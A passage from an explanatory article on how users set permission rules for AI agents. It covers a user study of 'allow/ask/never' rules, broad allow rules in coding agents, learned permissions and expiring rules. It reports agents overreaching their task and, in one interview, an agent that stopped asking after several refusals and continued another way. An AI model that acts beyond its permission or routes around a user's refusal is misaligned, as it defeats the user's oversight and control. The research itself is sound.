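*Share of prompts that people approved. The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask".*

The few firm rules worked as intended but had drawbacks. "Never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach but also 11 actions that the task required. "Allow" rules let 15 cases through. The groups did not differ reliably in how much control they reported feeling.

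### Could something else explain the result?

Overreach isn't always harmful. Nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, and someone who approves a lounge pass may want one. But even excluding the airport call, the rule-setters approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% among people asked to approve each action. The experiment shows that the rule-setters held the assistant to its task less strictly. It's weaker evidence that they came to more harm. Counting the approvals people regretted would measure that better.

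The approval rates also cover somewhat different people, because anyone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it. Those who did answer these prompts may have been more permissive. But the overall result holds if we count every automatic block as a refusal and every automatic approval as a yes. On that count, 60% of the system's overreach still went ahead in the group that set rules, against 40% in the group that was asked to approve everything.

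Tiredness is an unlikely cause, because the rule-setters answered 7 fewer prompts each. Harmful requests were also no rarer for them, since overreach made up about half of their prompts, compared with 39% for people who approved every action. Haste doesn't fit either, because the published times work out to about 9 seconds per prompt for the rule-setters and 8 for the people who approved every action.

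The four categories were broad, and three of them included both required actions and overreach, so a "never" rule could block something useful. That may be why so many people chose "ask". In the fourth category, private information, every action was overreach, but people could not have known that when they set their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" while only 10 chose "never". If all 35 had chosen "never" for private information and changed nothing else, the group would have blocked about 54% of its overreach, still less than the 60% blocked by people who were asked to approve everything.

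Assignment to the groups is a weaker point. The rule-setting group was too small after the first 100 submissions, so Yan put all new participants in it. These later recruits did not create the gap, which was even larger, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), among the 94 people who remained from the first 100 after exclusions. But only 16 of those 94 were rule-setters. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, a split this uneven would occur about once in 600 tries. The odds may have been unequal, or people may have left during the extra step of setting rules. If people did leave, those who stayed could have been unusually agreeable.

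Setting rules may also have reassured people. Someone who has told the assistant to ask first, and then sees it ask, may take the question as a sign that everything is working. An experimenter could test this guess by giving some people rules they had written and others identical rules written by somebody else. Both groups would see the same prompts, so any difference in their answers would come from having written the rules.

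People's advance answers were a poor guide to what they approved. Before the simulated day, every participant answered two example questions for each category. In 56 cases, a rule-setter answered "never" to an example but set the rule to "ask", and then saw a matching request. They approved 24 of these requests. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds when they saw the details, but a "never" rule would have held them to their first answer.

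In the experiment, 35 people set rules during one short, scripted session with no real money or accounts. It doesn't show what happens when people use their rules for months and revise them after a mistake. It does give a reason to check what users choose before treating a page of permission settings as protection, because users who set everything to "ask" will still get a permission prompt for every action.

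### Programmers choose "allow"

Users of coding agents seem to do the opposite. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Nearly everyone who wrote such a rule wrote a very broad one if those percentages are of all active users, or about half did if they are only of users who wrote rules.

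A rule that allows Python names a single tool but barely limits what the system can do, because a Python program can delete a folder, upload a customer list or start other programs. In auto mode, the software therefore suspends such broad rules and sends the commands to its automated check. Narrower rules still apply, and the broad ones return when the user leaves auto mode. Users can also write "hard deny" rules, which the check will not override even if someone in the organisation requests the action.

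The contrast with Yan's participants may be due to when people write the rule. Yan's participants chose before seeing any prompts, when being asked was not yet a burden. Programmers often write an "allow" rule after repeated interruptions, to stop the prompts. The programmers also know more about computers and do different work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. If timing does matter, it might be better for users to write rules after seeing a few prompts but before tiring of them.

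Many programmers state firm limits when asked directly. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator rights. Half said they constrained agents in advance, and 56.1% wanted finer controls. These answers describe what people intend, but Yan's participants often approved things they had earlier said they would never allow.

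The interviews also show how an agent can stay within a rule and still do what the rule was meant to prevent. One programmer gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and he could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. A rule against opening the password file doesn't necessarily forbid other ways of getting the password. Miller's list allows for this, since a person can rule out results as well as actions. But software can recognise an attempt to open a particular file more easily than every action that would lead to the same result.

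### Learning rules from past answers

A system could infer rules from people's earlier decisions so that they don't have to write them. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 Americans whether an imaginary assistant could share specific pieces of their data with specific tools. People could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's answer from their own past decisions and those of similar people.

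The model was right 85.1% of the time. It would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had said "never", and withheld data in 14.8% of the cases where she had said "always". When it answered only if it was highly confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only about a quarter of the requests, so the user would have to decide the rest.

Those figures come from the easier cases. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, which were less than half of all answers. The other answers applied only to a single occasion and may not reflect a stable preference that the model could learn. About 69% of the test decisions were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right about 69% of the time, even though it ignored every "never". The model was right 66.9% of the time with no record of a person's earlier decisions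 and 77.7% of the time with decisions from one to four earlier requests, so it quickly learned something about individuals.

Even a model that predicted people's answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Some of the questions asked for data that the task did not need. When participants wrongly thought this data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A model that learned from those answers would keep sharing it, and people would no longer see the questions that might make them reconsider.

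Yan suggests using past answers more cautiously. After the user approves several messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a rule for that person only, which the user would have to confirm. This keeps a tired user's approvals from becoming a permanent rule without anyone noticing, although a tired user may confirm the rule just as quickly.

### Why early rules miss later cases

When the traveller writes a rule, she is guessing what the agent will try to do. Her guess can be wrong because a category contains actions she would treat differently, because her circumstances change, or because the agent gets a new tool. Rules written by other people may not suit her either. Michael and Roesner give the example of a company that lets agents send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct a customer who uses a specialist travel agency, and would allow too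 much sharing for a customer who never wants her passport details sent.

#### Narrower rules

When a category is broad, "ask" can be the sensible choice. In an invented example, the assistant sends 100 messages a month, 80 to colleagues and 20 to clients. The traveller would object to 1% of the messages to colleagues and 20% of those to clients. An unwanted message costs her 50 euros, and a blocked useful one costs 2 euros because she has to send it herself. Each prompt costs her 0.50 euros, and she refuses 60% of the unwanted messages she sees and none of the others.

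| Rule | All 100 messages | The 80 to colleagues | The 20 to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | €240 | €40 | €200 |
| Ask | €146 | €56 | €90 |
| Never | €190 | €158 | €32 |

If she can set only one rule, "ask" is the cheapest. If she can set two, she should allow messages to colleagues and forbid messages to clients. This costs 72 euros in total, about half as much as "ask", and she never sees a prompt. So the people in Yan's experiment may have chosen "ask" because they had no better option within the categories.

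Narrow rules take longer to write. The published times imply that Yan's participants spent about 30 seconds on four rules. At that rate, 40 rules would take around five minutes, and people would probably make more mistakes. It may be enough to split only the categories in which the user's wishes vary most, for instance by recipient or price.

#### Examples and previews

Examples can show a user that she doesn't want the same thing every time. In Yan's experiment, people gave different answers to a category's two example questions in 66 cases and turned 53 of those into "ask" rules, which seems reasonable. But in 22 cases, both answers were "allow" or both were "never", and people made the matching rule only 11 times and chose "ask" 10 times. Examples alone may not get people to commit to an "allow" or "never" rule, even when their own answers agree.

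A preview of a rule's effects might help more. In *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (2021), Valerie Zhao and colleagues asked 107 people to pick the set of home-automation rules that matched a goal. In complicated cases, people did better when they saw how the outcomes differed than when they saw only how the wording of the rules differed. A travel assistant could similarly run a proposed rule over the past month's actions before the rule takes effect. The traveller would learn more from "This would have sent 14 messages without asking you, including two to clients" than from "Allow: send messages". Yan proposes a similar preview for "ask", with an estimate of how often the question would come back.

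The traveller can't learn from past actions about a kind of request that has never come up, so the outcome depends on what the software does when no rule matches. Yan's program asks the user, while the system in the experiment ran actions outside the four categories without asking. This did no harm because all five such actions were part of the task, but a real agent could take actions that aren't.

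#### Rules that end

Some rules should expire when the reason for them ends. The rule "Book anything under 200 euros" may suit a traveller during a week when she is changing her plans every day, but not a month later. Yet Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 permission systems from research that they reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a rule later, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems updated their rules based on the user's answers but didn't let the user prevent or reverse the update.

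The commercial agents generally did better, with exceptions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, new sessions started without the permissions from earlier ones. But if a user returned to an earlier session, the agent could still access the folders she had opened to it, and Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that access within the app.

An expiry date limits how long a bad rule can do damage, but it also brings back the prompts the rule was meant to prevent. If every rule lapsed after a week, the traveller might renew them all without reading them. Tying each rule to its purpose would make more sense, so that permission to spend ends with the trip and permission to message a client ends with the project. A tool that gains a new ability should probably lose its old permissions too, because the traveller let it edit her calendar when it could not yet send invitations.
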